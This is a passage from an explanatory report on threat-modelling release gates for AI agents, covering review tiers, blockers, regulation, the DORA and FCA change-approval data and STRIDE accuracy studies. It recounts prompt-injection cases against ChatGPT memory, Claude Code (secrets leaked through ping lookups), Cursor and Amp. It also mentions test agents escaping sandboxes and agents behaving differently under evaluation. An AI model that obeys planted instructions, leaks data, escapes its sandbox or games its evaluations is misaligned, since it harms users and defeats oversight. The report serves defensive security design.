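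A team could also get around the tiers by splitting one Tier 3 agent into two Tier 2 agents, one that reads confidential files and another that sends email, and letting the first pass text to the second. The gate has to apply to the combined permissions of agents that act on each other's output.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would leave the third column empty. But in the same guidance they observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so in practice a gate needs a top tier.

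Internal tests should also pass through the gate if the agent can reach live systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, lists threat modelling first among its key actions. Testers need to work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. The guidance focuses on tests where agents can run code or use credentials and networks, or where testers have reduced the model's safeguards. A test with weakened safeguards may need a stricter gate than the finished product.

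### What the team hands over

Much of the submission is the threat model already described, which covers the assets, data flow diagram, threats, countermeasures and residual risks. The reviewer also needs material that the team didn't write for the review. The most important item is a list of the agent's actual permissions, exported from the systems that grant them. By comparing this list with the diagram, the reviewer can find a flaw within minutes, such as a payroll folder that the diagram leaves out.

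The submission for a Tier 2 or Tier 3 agent might contain:

- the threat model, with its assumptions written out
- the exported permissions, and the expiry date of each credential
- the exact model version, standing instructions and tools that the team will release
- the results of tests, including failures
- instructions for stopping the agent and undoing its recent actions
- the names of the people who accept each residual risk

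A threat model should list its assumptions under their own heading, because even a carefully reasoned model can be useless if its assumptions don't hold where the system runs. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance recommends that medical device makers assume hospital networks are hostile and that an attacker can alter, drop and replay messages. Similarly, a team building an agent should assume that anyone who can write to its inbox is trying to give it orders. A team that assumes otherwise should have to say so where the reviewer will see it.

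Many companies buy the model, and sometimes the whole agent, from someone else. The UK government's AI cyber security code requires developers to disclose any threats they can't resolve, so that the organisations running the system can include them in their own threat models. If a supplier won't say which attacks still work, the buyer's team should record that as a risk and find someone willing to accept it in writing. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised in July that organisations validate third-party tools and integrations before deployment.

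### Who reviews, and how independent they are

GitLab's Threat Model Agent drafts a threat model for an engineer to review. It asks the engineer about a new feature, then produces a data flow diagram, a table of threats and a classification of the data. It follows PASTA, a method that works through a system from an attacker's point of view, and sorts the threats by STRIDE category. The engineer confirms each threat before it goes into the document, and the agent can score the result against a 22-point checklist.

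Two human reviews follow. The engineer's own team compares the diagram with how the feature works, removes false positives and adds threats the agent missed. The application security team then reviews the finished document. GitLab says the first review doesn't replace the second and that the agent's output is "never final". Staff have to choose the agent's model themselves, and GitLab tells them in its handbook to select at least Opus 5, because smaller models cover threats noticeably worse.

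The order of the two reviews makes sense. The feature team knows that the diagram shows a connection nobody built, which an outsider could easily miss. The security team has seen the same mistake in other features. It also has no launch date to protect, and the deadline problem would return if the feature team reviewed alone.

If the company uses the same model to draft the document and later to check it, the check may well miss whatever the draft missed. For a Tier 3 agent, at least one reviewer should sketch the system and list its worst threats before opening the AI's draft. Comparing that list with the draft also gives a rough idea of what both may have missed.

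Reviewers can be independent to different degrees: another engineer, a central security team, an internal audit department that reports to the board, an outside firm, a regulator. Each step reduces the reviewer's stake in the launch and usually their knowledge of the product. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that external evaluations and safety frameworks have multiplied, while the structure of assurance inside AI companies has had comparatively little attention. That gap matters for a release gate because companies will make most gate decisions as part of routine work, without outsiders.

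A reviewer can easily look independent on an organisation chart without being so in practice. It helps if the reviewer's manager is not the executive who promised the launch date, and if the reviewer can take a disagreement to the board without that executive's permission. Under the FDA's guidance, test reports should state how independent the testers were of the designers, which is a smaller measure that any gate could easily adopt.

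### What blocks a release

A decision rule can be short. The reviewer approves the release only if:

1. the threat model matches the system that the team will actually release
2. every threat above an agreed score has a countermeasure that passed its test
3. a person with the authority to refuse has accepted each residual risk
4. none of the fixed blockers applies

With MATRA's scores, a company might block release for any threat scored 6 or 9 and require a signature for any scored 3 or 4. But MATRA's ratings depend on judgement, and a team two weeks from launch has an incentive to rate a threat as only Moderate. Microsoft's reviewers dealt with the same temptation by re-examining bugs that developers had relabelled as harmless. The reviewer should therefore set the final score, and the record should show what the team first proposed.

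Fixed blockers remove the argument over scores for a few conditions that no schedule can excuse. Three candidates follow from the cases above:

- text from outsiders can set off an irreversible action, with no check outside the model
- the operators can't revoke the agent's credentials while it is working
- the agent can change its own permissions or delete its own log

Reviewers need deadlines too. If a security team takes three months to review a handbook chatbot, other teams will soon call their agents "pilots" to avoid the queue. One solution is to set a fixed response time for each tier and send overdue requests to a senior manager. A missed deadline should never count as approval, because an overworked reviewer would then approve the most complicated agents by default.

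A blocking decision is easier to accept when it states the conditions for resuming. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one evaluation took sustained action against real people. It said it would first tighten controls on internet access, introduce real-time monitoring, and reassess how it designs evaluations and their environments. AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had made all three changes by 1 October and could resume most of the work. Because the pause followed an incident, it doesn't show whether a gate would have prevented one. It is still a good model for a blocking decision because everyone knew in advance what would end the pause.

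A check before release can stop a major product. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Those tests examined the model's behaviour and were not a threat model of an agent and its permissions.

### Exceptions that run out

Every gate has exceptions, and a badly designed gate lets through agents that it should have stopped. Suppose the office assistant is ready except for one countermeasure, the approval screen that shows the original receipt, and the head of finance wants to start using the assistant before the end of the quarter. If the request is flatly refused, the department may just run the assistant unofficially.

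An exception should state which countermeasure is missing, what will temporarily replace it, who requested the exception, who granted it and when it expires. Here the substitute could be a clerk who checks every claim against its receipt for 30 days. Whoever grants the exception should not benefit from it.

The expiry date should be enforced automatically, because people are slow to act on a date in a spreadsheet. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, and such credentials can also enforce an exception's time limit. The company issues the assistant a credential for the expense system that stops working after 30 days. If the approval screen is still missing on day 31, the assistant can read mail but can't file claims. The team then has to ask for an extension, whereas with a permanent credential someone else would have had to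 notice that the exception had expired.

A second extension should need approval from a more senior person than the first. The board should also see how many exceptions are open, because if half of Tier 3 agents run on exceptions, the gate is not mandatory in practice.

An emergency fix to a running agent, such as removing a permission or repairing a flaw, should not have to wait for a full review, because the delay could prolong the danger. The team can release the fix at once, provided that it gives the agent no new access and a reviewer looks at it within a few days.

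Approval can also be granted in stages. The directorate's agentic guidance recommends phased deployment, in which an agent's access and autonomy grow as its operators learn how it behaves. The procurement agent could spend its first month recommending payments for a person to approve, and its second approving those under €500 itself. Each stage would be a small release with its own evidence. This suits agents better than a single yes or no, although it only works if somebody can also return the agent to an earlier stage.

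### From findings to tests

A threat model improves security only if someone acts on its findings. GitLab's handbook recommends giving each threat an issue (an entry in the company's task tracker) with an assignee and a due date. Its sample table links each threat to a test or an issue, and an application security engineer reviews the mitigation before the new code goes into the product. Under the handbook, teams should also tell the staff who build attack detectors about particular risks, so that attacks exploiting them can trigger an alarm after release.

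The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using threat models to define the scenarios for evaluating agents. One of its own scenarios shows how. A company gives an update agent wide access so that it can install patches. A malicious insider with no administrator's rights asks it to apply a patch and, while it is there, "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to. That story turns directly into a test, as do several threats to the office assistant:

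| Threat | Test | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| The update agent deletes logs for a user without the right to do so | An ordinary user asks for a patch and a log clean-up | Any log disappears |
| The office assistant emails the payroll file to a stranger | Testers order the agent software to send a file to an unapproved address | One message leaves |
| Hidden text in an email takes control of the model | Testers send 300 such emails | The model obeys more often than the agreed limit |
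| A planted instruction ends up in the assistant's notes | Testers hide a "preference" in a supplier's email | A note appears without the employee's confirmation |
| The operators can't stop the agent | Testers revoke its credentials in the middle of a task | Any later action succeeds |

The second test simulates a model that an attacker already controls, without running the real model, and checks whether the software around it stays secure. Since that software follows fixed rules, a single failure shows a flaw, and a pass should remain valid until somebody changes the code or the settings.

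The third test measures a rate, and the result is easy to overrate. If the model's true rate of obeying were 1%, the chance that it would obey none of the 300 emails would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that sees it obey none can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1% for emails like the ones it tried. But an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a model with a 1% rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a real attacker will also write emails that the testers didn't think of.

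The directorate adds that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, which is another reason to base the decision mainly on the tests of the surrounding software. All of these tests should go into an automatic suite that reruns whenever the company changes the model, tools or instructions, so that each new version is checked for the problems found in the first review.

### What existing rules require

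Most official texts on agents recommend threat modelling but leave the release decision to the company. Two examples are the guidance on deploying agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, and the directorate's November guidance, which covers test environments and excludes production systems. A company can ignore either without breaking the law.

The UK code, published in 2025, uses firmer language. Developers and operators "shall" analyse threats and manage the risks, and do so again when settings change. Operators must also test a system before they deploy it. But the code is voluntary, so these requirements apply only to those who choose to follow it. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has since turned the code into a European standard, EN 304 223. Such a standard gains force when a customer writes it into a contract or a law refers to it.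 The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* is a step towards this, as its stated aim is to support specifications for future assurance and certification programmes.

British legislation now in preparation focuses on incidents after they occur. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October 2026 to deal with loss-of-control risks, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). They cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and the review of serious incidents. Such reports could be good material for a gate's tests, but a duty to report an accident doesn't require anyone to look for its causes before launch.

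The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, does contain a go/no-go decision. By signing its safety and security chapter, developers of the most powerful models commit to assessing systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, and to proceeding only if they judge those risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, though the AI Act imposes the underlying duties on these developers. But the decision is about the model, so a model could pass and a company that builds on it could still give its office assistant access to the payroll folder without the model's developer knowing.

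Medical devices are the best precedent for a gate required by law. Since March 2023, a US manufacturer seeking permission to sell a device that contains software and can connect to the internet has had to give the FDA a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities and a list of the software components. It must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. It can't sell the device without the FDA's permission. The statute doesn't mention threat models, but the FDA's non-binding guidance recommends including one in the application. The arrangement works because a manufacturer that leaves out the threat model has to persuade the same officials in some other way.

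The comparison is limited because an infusion pump has one purpose and a manufacturer who controls its design, while a general agent's purpose depends on what its user asks it to do. The FDA also has a staff of reviewers and a long history of rejecting products. No agency has a comparable role for AI agents, and a law that required threat models without funding reviewers would mostly produce paperwork.

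The US government has so far preferred promises. Under a presidential order, the government asks for an early look at powerful models that AI companies are about to release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports. On 29 September 2026 the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

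- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from accessing technical systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

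These would be useful parts of a gate. The internal team resembles Microsoft's central reviewers, and it could take disagreements to the board committee. But the layers include no threat model, and no release has to wait for the auditor's opinion. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements.

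The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still release a new agent in February 2027 that no auditor has examined.

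| Rule or practice | Threat model | Legal force | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's development lifecycle | Required | Company policy | Yes |
| GitLab handbook | Recommended, in a set format | Company guidance | Security staff review mitigations before code joins the product; no stated release block |
| Australian Signals Directorate on agents | Recommended | None | No |
| Australian Signals Directorate on test environments | Recommended | None | No |
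| UK code and ETSI standard | Required of those who adopt them | Voluntary, unless a contract or law refers to them | Only through such a contract or law |
| US medical device rules | Recommended in guidance | Binding statute behind the guidance | Yes |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Covers systemic risks of the model | Voluntary code, with binding duties in the AI Act | Yes, by the signatory's own decision |
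| White House accord | Not included | None | No |

### Which AI companies publish a requirement

Microsoft has the clearest published rule, since its review of threat models covers every product and its agents are products. Microsoft is not one of the six companies that signed the White House accord. GitLab publishes its method in more detail, but its handbook page has no rule that a missing or unfinished threat model delays a release.

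Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all publish safety frameworks, but none appears to have published a rule requiring a reviewed threat model of every agent's tools, data and permissions before launch. They may well have such rules internally, but a customer deciding whether to give one of their agents access to a mailbox can't check, and would have to ask for the threat model as a condition of buying.

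## The case for testing, built-in limits or continuous review instead

A company that publishes no requirement for threat modelling before release may prefer to have its engineers attack the finished agent to see what breaks, build limits into the software so that a misbehaving model can't do much harm, or review each small change as developers make it. Hardly anyone objects to these measures, but people disagree about whether a company that does them well gains anything more by holding a release until somebody has reviewed a threat model.

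### Let attack testing decide

If the company replaced the office assistant's language model, the data flow diagram would stay the same. But one model might obey hidden instructions in 20% of emails and the other in 0.2%, and the only way to find out is to test both models with emails that contain such instructions.

Red teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find flaws, also tests the product as built, including mistakes that don't appear in the threat model's diagrams. Evidence from real attacks supports the case for testing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents and cites the same security researcher, J. Rehberger, for ten of them. Whatever analysis the makers of ChatGPT, Claude Code and Devin had done before release, one outside researcher still found ways to attack their products.

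Tests also give figures that a manager can compare from one version to the next. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose several that a team can calculate from records of an agent's runs, such as an Unsafe Action Rate and a Time-to-Contain. A rating of Moderate or High in a threat model depends much more on who took part in the modelling.

People who favour a gate can accept almost all of this and still object to basing the release decision on tests. Someone has to decide which actions are unsafe before anyone can calculate an Unsafe Action Rate. If the office assistant sends a spreadsheet to an outside accountant, it could be doing ordinary work or leaking data.

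Testers also have to choose where to attack. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list eight kinds of entry point: the text a model reads, document indexing, document retrieval, tools, cloud services, memory, other agents and the supply chain. A team that sends the assistant thousands of hostile emails, because emails are easy to write, has tested only part of one kind of entry point.

The invented figures in the assistant's attack tree show how much this can matter. Suppose the team tests and repairs the email route until hidden text in an email never works. Hidden text in a shared document still works 10% of the time, and when it does, the payroll file leaves the company 65% of the time. The risk per attempt is 0.10 × 0.65 = 6.5%, down from 18.2%. The test report would show no successful attacks, but an outsider who thought of using a shared document would succeed about once in fifteen attempts.

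Some attacks also take longer than the test. An instruction planted in the assistant's notes may have no effect for weeks. Testers usually reset an agent between trials so that one trial can't affect the next. That is good practice for measuring a rate, but it erases the planted instruction before it can take effect.

Tests can do damage too, like the one that produced the false murder tip in Philadelphia, so some analysis has to come before them.

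This reply is right that testing needs some analysis beforehand, but it doesn't show, as supporters of a gate would like, that the developers must write the analysis down or that a reviewer must sign it. A good tester already knows where weaknesses are likely, and an outsider like Rehberger works without the developers' diagrams.

The two sides would act differently only when an agent passes its tests but its threat model is inadequate. A company that trusts its testers would release the agent, while a company that uses threat modelling as a release gate would wait. Both would wait if the agent failed its tests.

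### Build the limits in

An operating system checks each file request from an untrusted program and refuses those that break its rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that engineers should treat the model inside an agent the same way. The researchers make no assumption about whether the model is robust, confused or hostile.

In this design, everything the model tries to do to the outside world, including opening files, running commands, using the network and saving notes, crosses an action boundary. There, software called a reference monitor checks each request against a written policy and permits or refuses it. Text from outside can never expand what the policy permits. The monitor, the policy, the sandbox and the underlying operating system make up the trusted computing base, the part that has to work correctly for the rest to be safe. Engineers try to keep it small because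 an attacker, or the model itself, could exploit any extra piece.

A built-in limit applies whatever causes the agent to misbehave, whereas review before release depends on the reviewer imagining what might go wrong. If the agent software can't send mail to strangers, the mail won't go out, whether the request came from an injected instruction, a misunderstanding or a misaligned model.

The researchers draw on five established security principles and record which of them each of the eleven attacks broke.

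| Principle | What it requires | In the office assistant | Attacks that broke it, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the access that the task needs | No access to the payroll folder | 6 |
| Tamper resistance | The agent can't alter the software or rules that restrain it | The assistant can't edit its list of approved addresses | 2 |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request, with no way round | Replies containing images get the same check as emails | 3 |
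| Secure information flow | Confidential data can't reach untrusted places, even indirectly | Payroll figures can't end up inside a web address | 11 |
| Allowance for human weakness | The design expects people to misread prompts and misconfigure settings | The approval screen shows the original receipt | 2 |

The counts are rough. The researchers also blame excessive privilege for the ChatGPT attack described below, but leave it out of their summary table. And they sorted the attacks in hindsight, which is much easier than applying the principles to a product before anyone has attacked it. Still, all eleven attacks involved data flowing somewhere it shouldn't have.

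The ChatGPT attack used the Mac app's "Memories" feature, which saves a user's preferences for later conversations. Hidden instructions on a web page or in a document made the app save the attacker's orders as a memory. From then on, the app sent every conversation to the attacker's server inside the address of an invisible image, even if the user had opened the page or document only once.

Tamper resistance would have limited this attack by keeping a stranger's text out of a store that the app treats as the user's own wishes. Control over information flow would also have kept the conversations from leaving, even after the attacker had planted the memory. The office assistant's threat model covers both weaknesses, with an entry for poisoned notes and a branch for image addresses. But anyone drawing up such a list today has the benefit of knowing about this attack.

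When Rehberger attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it already had a limit that required a person's approval for many of the commands that could send data to unknown places. The commands that needed no approval mistakenly included ping, which checks whether another machine is reachable. To reach a machine by name, a computer first looks the name up, and that lookup can carry data out. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and send them out through these lookups.

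The principle of least privilege would have limited the damage. An agent that repairs code rarely needs to contact arbitrary addresses, even with a harmless-looking command.

The Claude Code case is also the best example for supporters of a gate. The software enforced the approval rule, but the list of exempt commands wrongly included ping, which can send data out. Stronger enforcement would have applied the same flawed list. Someone has to decide what goes on such a list, and someone else should check which of the permitted commands can send data out, although that reviewer might also have missed ping.

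The researchers concede that enforcing a policy doesn't establish that the policy expresses what its makers wanted, and they describe checking this as an open research problem. Part of the difficulty is that people state their wishes in broad terms, such as "do not share sensitive data", while the monitor receives a request to contact a certain server. Somebody has to translate the broad wish into a rule about such requests, and if a language model does this, the guarantee again depends on a language model.

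An Android developer can choose an app's permissions from a list once, but an agent's permissions would ideally change with every request.

One partial remedy is to label data and track where it goes, but current methods quickly become too strict. Suppose the office assistant reads a supplier's invoice, labelled "untrusted", and then a salary table, labelled "confidential". Everything it writes afterwards has to carry both labels, because nobody can yet tell which parts of a model's output came from which input. The monitor would then block even a reply to a lunch invitation. Designers can allow exceptions, but someone has to authorise each kind.

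A gate would also check that the limits are switched on. One of the eleven attacks, on the code editor Cursor, worked only where a developer had turned off a confirmation step or enabled an automatic mode. Another worked because the coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file, an ability that is one of the fixed blockers suggested earlier. OpenAI's test agents were also running in sandboxes, but they got around them through a shared service and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

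Supporters of built-in limits would put the right rules into the platform once, so that every team inherits them. Parameterised queries, for example, protect a website from SQL injection even if its developers know nothing about threat modelling. If a platform's maker corrects a bad list of exceptions, the correction reaches every agent on the platform, whereas a review of one agent helps only that agent. The researchers also point out that tightening a policy keeps every earlier prohibition in force, provided that enforcement works. Retraining a model, by contrast, may remove an old defence while adding a new one.

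Of the three alternatives, built-in limits have the strongest case. A company that could have only one safeguard should probably choose limits enforced outside the model because, unlike a document, they act on every request after release. The gate would then only need to settle the rules for a particular agent and confirm that they are working. The bad list of exceptions, the editable settings file and the disabled confirmation step are all cases where the rules were wrong or weren't working.

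### Review every small change

Many developers who dislike gates are thinking of change approval boards, which are committees, usually of managers, that approve changes to a company's software before they go live. DevOps, a set of practices that brings together the people who write software and the people who run it, developed partly in reaction to such boards. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group at Google, has tested whether the boards work.

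DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people about how their organisations deliver software. DORA sorted respondents into four groups by how often they released changes, how long a finished change took to go live, how quickly they recovered from a failure, and how many changes failed. The lowest-performing group released changes between once a month and once every six months, and typically 46–60% of its changes degraded the service and needed a fix. In each of the other groups, the figure was 0–15%.

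In DORA's survey, respondents whose organisations required an outside body or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest performance group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval, which is meant to reduce risk, was associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top performance group.

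DORA's explanation is that approval takes time, so teams save up their changes and release them in large batches. A large batch is more likely to break something, and the change that caused the problem is harder to find. The survey data supported this explanation. DORA also warned that companies often respond to a bad release by adding approvals, which it expected to make matters worse.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* describes the alternative. A colleague on the same team reviews each change, automated tests run immediately, and only changes that look risky get extra scrutiny. Security controls are built into the platform and development tools, so nobody has to check them by hand. DORA also argues that a distant committee may not understand what a change will do.

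*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, draws on records as well as opinions. It covers more than a million changes that financial firms made to live systems in 2019, and its main figures come from 23 firms. Approval boards passed over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. The firms made nearly 68,000 major changes, which caused 2,600 incidents, a rate of 3.8%, compared with 1.6% for changes of all types. Emergency changes, which skip or speed up some of the usual checks, caused new incidents only 1.5% of the time.

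These figures weaken the case that committee approval makes a release safe, but by less than they appear to. Major changes are riskier anyway, so the higher rate doesn't show that the boards failed. An approval rate of 90% could mean that the board approves changes with little scrutiny, or that teams fix the obvious problems before they apply. An emergency repair may not count as causing an incident if one is already open. The FCA also found that firms with longer-established governance had fewer incidents per change, and that firms doing more of their development by DevOps methods had slightly more failures, though the sample was too small to support a conclusion. Firms that made smaller and more frequent releases did better, as DORA would predict.

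There is a further reason to review AI agents continuously. A developer can give an agent a new tool or rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, after which the approved threat model no longer describes the agent. AI tools also increase the amount of software that teams deliver, but often reduce stability, according to *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025).

Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, describe a way to keep the analysis up to date. They built a tool called TITO, which puts threat modelling into the pipeline, the automatic sequence of checks that runs whenever a developer proposes a change to the code. If a developer adds a calendar tool to the office assistant, for example, the process would go like this:

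1. The developer submits the change as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code into the product.
2. TITO scans the code for assets, data flows, connections to language models, tools and memory.
3. It lists possible threats, using a variant of STRIDE and MAESTRO's layers.
4. It compares the list with the one for the existing code and posts only the new or altered threats beside the proposal.
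5. If any of them exceeds a severity that the team has chosen, the pipeline blocks the merge.

Leath and Huang tried the scanner on an assistant that could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds it found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. One finding was that a user's text went to the model, and the model's output went to the tools, with no permission check along the way. A reviewer would want to know this, but few human reviewers could trace 169 data flows for every pull request.

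Leath and Huang give no figures for how many real threats TITO misses or how many of its reports are false. In their example, the most severe finding was that an OpenAI API key passed from the configuration into a request to an external server. If that server belongs to OpenAI, the program was using the key as intended, to identify itself to the service, and the finding was a false alarm.

TITO also reads only code, so it covers the first three of MAESTRO's seven layers. If an administrator gave the office assistant access to the payroll folder through a settings page, the code would not change, so TITO would report nothing.

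After scanning dozens of agents, Leath and Huang concluded that every agent with access to tools has critical findings. A pipeline that blocked every critical threat would therefore reject all such agents. Comparing each change with the existing code avoids this, but it takes the existing threats as given. Someone still has to review those threats and either accept them or demand repairs, which is roughly the purpose of a release gate.

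Supporters of a gate have several objections to the survey evidence. DORA asked about general approval of changes to ordinary software in 2019, not security reviews of a design, and only about 1% of its respondents worked in information security. It defined a failed change as one that degraded the service, so a change that let an assistant email the payroll file to a stranger would have counted as a success if the service kept working.

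The survey's design limits what it can show even about ordinary software:

- DORA recruited people through mailing lists, social media and their acquaintances, so the sample leaned towards organisations that already knew about DevOps.
- Everyone answered at one point in time. If companies add approvals after bad releases, as DORA itself observed, then failures may cause approval boards as well as the other way round.
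- Two of the four measures concern speed. A board that takes a month to decide lowers a team's score directly, whether or not it makes the software safer.
- The link between change approval and delivery performance was one of the statistically weaker ones in DORA's model, significant at the 5% level when most of the others reached 0.1%.

The ratio of 2.6 also makes the difference sound larger than it is. DORA put 12% of respondents in the lowest group. If the ratio compares probabilities, at most about 31% of those with formal approval (2.6 × 12%) were in that group, so more than two-thirds were not.

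DORA also supports security review. Its *Pervasive security* recommends one for every major feature, early enough to influence the design, and says the review can be "a gating factor" before development begins. It adds that the review must not slow development down. It also says that many developers don't know the common security risks, which is a problem for any plan that relies on a colleague from the same team to spot them. There are too few specialists to take over the job, as DORA quotes a ratio of one security specialist to every hundred developers in large companies.

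Reviewing changes one at a time can also miss a danger that builds up over several of them. In March, a developer lets the office assistant read the payroll folder so that it can count staff by department. In May, a different developer lets it send calendar invitations to people outside the company. Each change looks reasonable to its reviewer, but together they make it possible for the assistant to send salary data outside the company. A scanner that recalculates every data path after each change might catch this if both permissions appear in the code. A reviewer who looks at the whole agent has a better chance, but only if somebody requests that review after the May change.

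For AI agents, the DORA findings are therefore a good argument against sending every change to a committee, but a weak one against reviewing a design before its first release. A pipeline that blocks a merge is also a gate, though a small, frequent and automated one.

### Where the views really part

Everyone in this debate wants some analysis, some testing and some limits outside the model. What divides them is three questions of fact.

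One disagreement is whether threat models find real flaws. Supporters of a gate believe a careful team with a diagram will find weaknesses testers would not have thought to look for. Sceptics expect a long list of theoretical threats that omits the serious flaw because nobody drew the part of the system that contains it. Researchers could settle this by giving the same system to analysts and to testers and counting the real flaws each group finds.

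Another question is how often to review an agent. Review at release makes sense if the agent stays much the same until somebody deliberately gives it more access. Review of every change makes sense if risks enter through changes small enough for a colleague or a scanner to spot them. The right frequency depends on how quickly agents change in practice, and on how much of that change happens outside the code.

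The hardest question is whether a threat-modelling gate adds enough to the other safeguards to justify the delay. Suppose a review finds ten flaws, but attack testing would have found seven of them anyway and limits outside the model would have made another two harmless. The company has then delayed its release for one flaw, which is worthwhile if that flaw would have let a stranger empty the company's bank account.

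## Whether threat models find real flaws: experiments and field studies

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of analysts and testers working on the same AI agent. Existing measurements come almost entirely from ordinary software, and students did much of the analysis.

To measure recall, researchers need a list of what a threat model should find. They can work out which threats apply to a system, or they can choose a system whose flaws somebody has already listed. The first approach measures recall for threats and the second measures recall for flaws, which can differ widely.

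### STRIDE in the classroom

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) published what they describe as the first measurements of STRIDE, the technique Microsoft was by then using on all its products. They had 57 final-year master's students in computer science use it to analyse a newspaper's digital publishing platform.

The core of the study covered 41 students in ten teams. Each team received about 50 pages of documentation, drew a data flow diagram of all or part of the platform, and searched it for threats using a catalogue of twelve threat trees. A threat tree starts from a general threat, such as tampering with a data flow, and branches into specific ways of carrying it out. The teams had about ten days, and project work counted for roughly half the course grade, which gave them an incentive to make an effort.

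Two of the researchers marked the reports independently and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. They accepted a threat as valid if it matched an entry in the catalogue, applied to the platform and came with a realistic description. Any applicable catalogue entry that a team left out counted as missed.

The average team reported 21.1 valid threats and 4.9 invalid ones, and missed 38.7. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. Teams found 1.8 valid threats an hour, or 0.9 an hour when the time spent writing them up is included.

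Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 of the 55 threats on its answer key, and another found 8 of 60. The median team found about 26%, but two strong teams raised the average considerably, to 36%.

The teams spent 25 hours on average, and those that spent longer did not find more valid threats. With only ten teams, the study could detect only a strong link, and the students recorded their own hours. Still, the result gives managers planning a gate no evidence that another week of work would fix a thin threat model.

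Teams that rated the search for threats as harder found more of them (a correlation of 0.81), and Scandariato and colleagues suggest that these teams understood the task better. Most students did not realise how much they had missed. This is a problem for the last of the four questions, "Did we do a good enough job?", if the team answers it about its own work.

In the third year, 16 more students in four teams analysed a version of the platform to which they had added login and access controls. Their diagrams were more than three times as large, and the work took 74 hours on average. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31, and the teams found 0.5 valid threats an hour. Only one researcher marked these reports, and four teams are too few to establish whether the small drop was real. But recall was still low, so the earlier low recall evidently didn't occur just because the system had no security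 in it.

All these figures count threats. The students worked from documents, and nobody attacked a running platform to see which threats would have succeeded. The marking also depended on the catalogue, so teams got no credit for finding a valid threat outside it and no penalty for missing one. That hardly matters for a newspaper's website, but a team analysing an AI agent could score 100% against that catalogue without considering prompt injection.

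The third year did produce some evidence that the exercise improves designs. Before using STRIDE, the teams had to write security requirements for login and access. All of them assumed that some kind of login existed, and none wrote a rule about who could delete information. After using STRIDE, they required hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and encrypted transmission of credentials. There was no comparison group, and people usually do better on a second attempt at a task, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

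### Two variants and a replication

An analyst can apply STRIDE to each element of the diagram or to each interaction between two elements. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) tested both variants with 110 students, who analysed a home monitoring system. In this system, sensors in a house send readings through a gateway to a cloud service that alerts the owner. Precision did not differ significantly between the element variant (0.62) and the interaction variant (0.58), but recall did.

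Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the comparison on the same system with 45 students, nearly all in pairs. The pairs had about two hours, half the time allowed in the original. Precision was much lower, at 0.40 for the element variant and 0.43 for the interaction variant. One pair submitted 70 entries, of which 7 were valid, and two pairs submitted no valid entries. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall and, as in the original experiment, counted threats rather than flaws.

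The study doesn't show that most entries in a typical threat model are mistaken, because most of these students were new to secure design and the course graded them only on taking part. The marking was also strict, because an entry without a description or an assumption counted as invalid even if the threat was plausible. That strictness is defensible, since a reviewer at a release gate can't do much with an entry that reads only "gateway, tampering".

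The choice of variant seems to matter little. The element variant had slightly higher precision in the original experiment and slightly lower precision in the replication, and neither difference was significant. Precision differed far more between the two experiments, at roughly 0.6 and 0.4, than between the variants. A company writing the rules for a release gate would do better to focus on who does the analysis, how much time they have and what a complete entry looks like.

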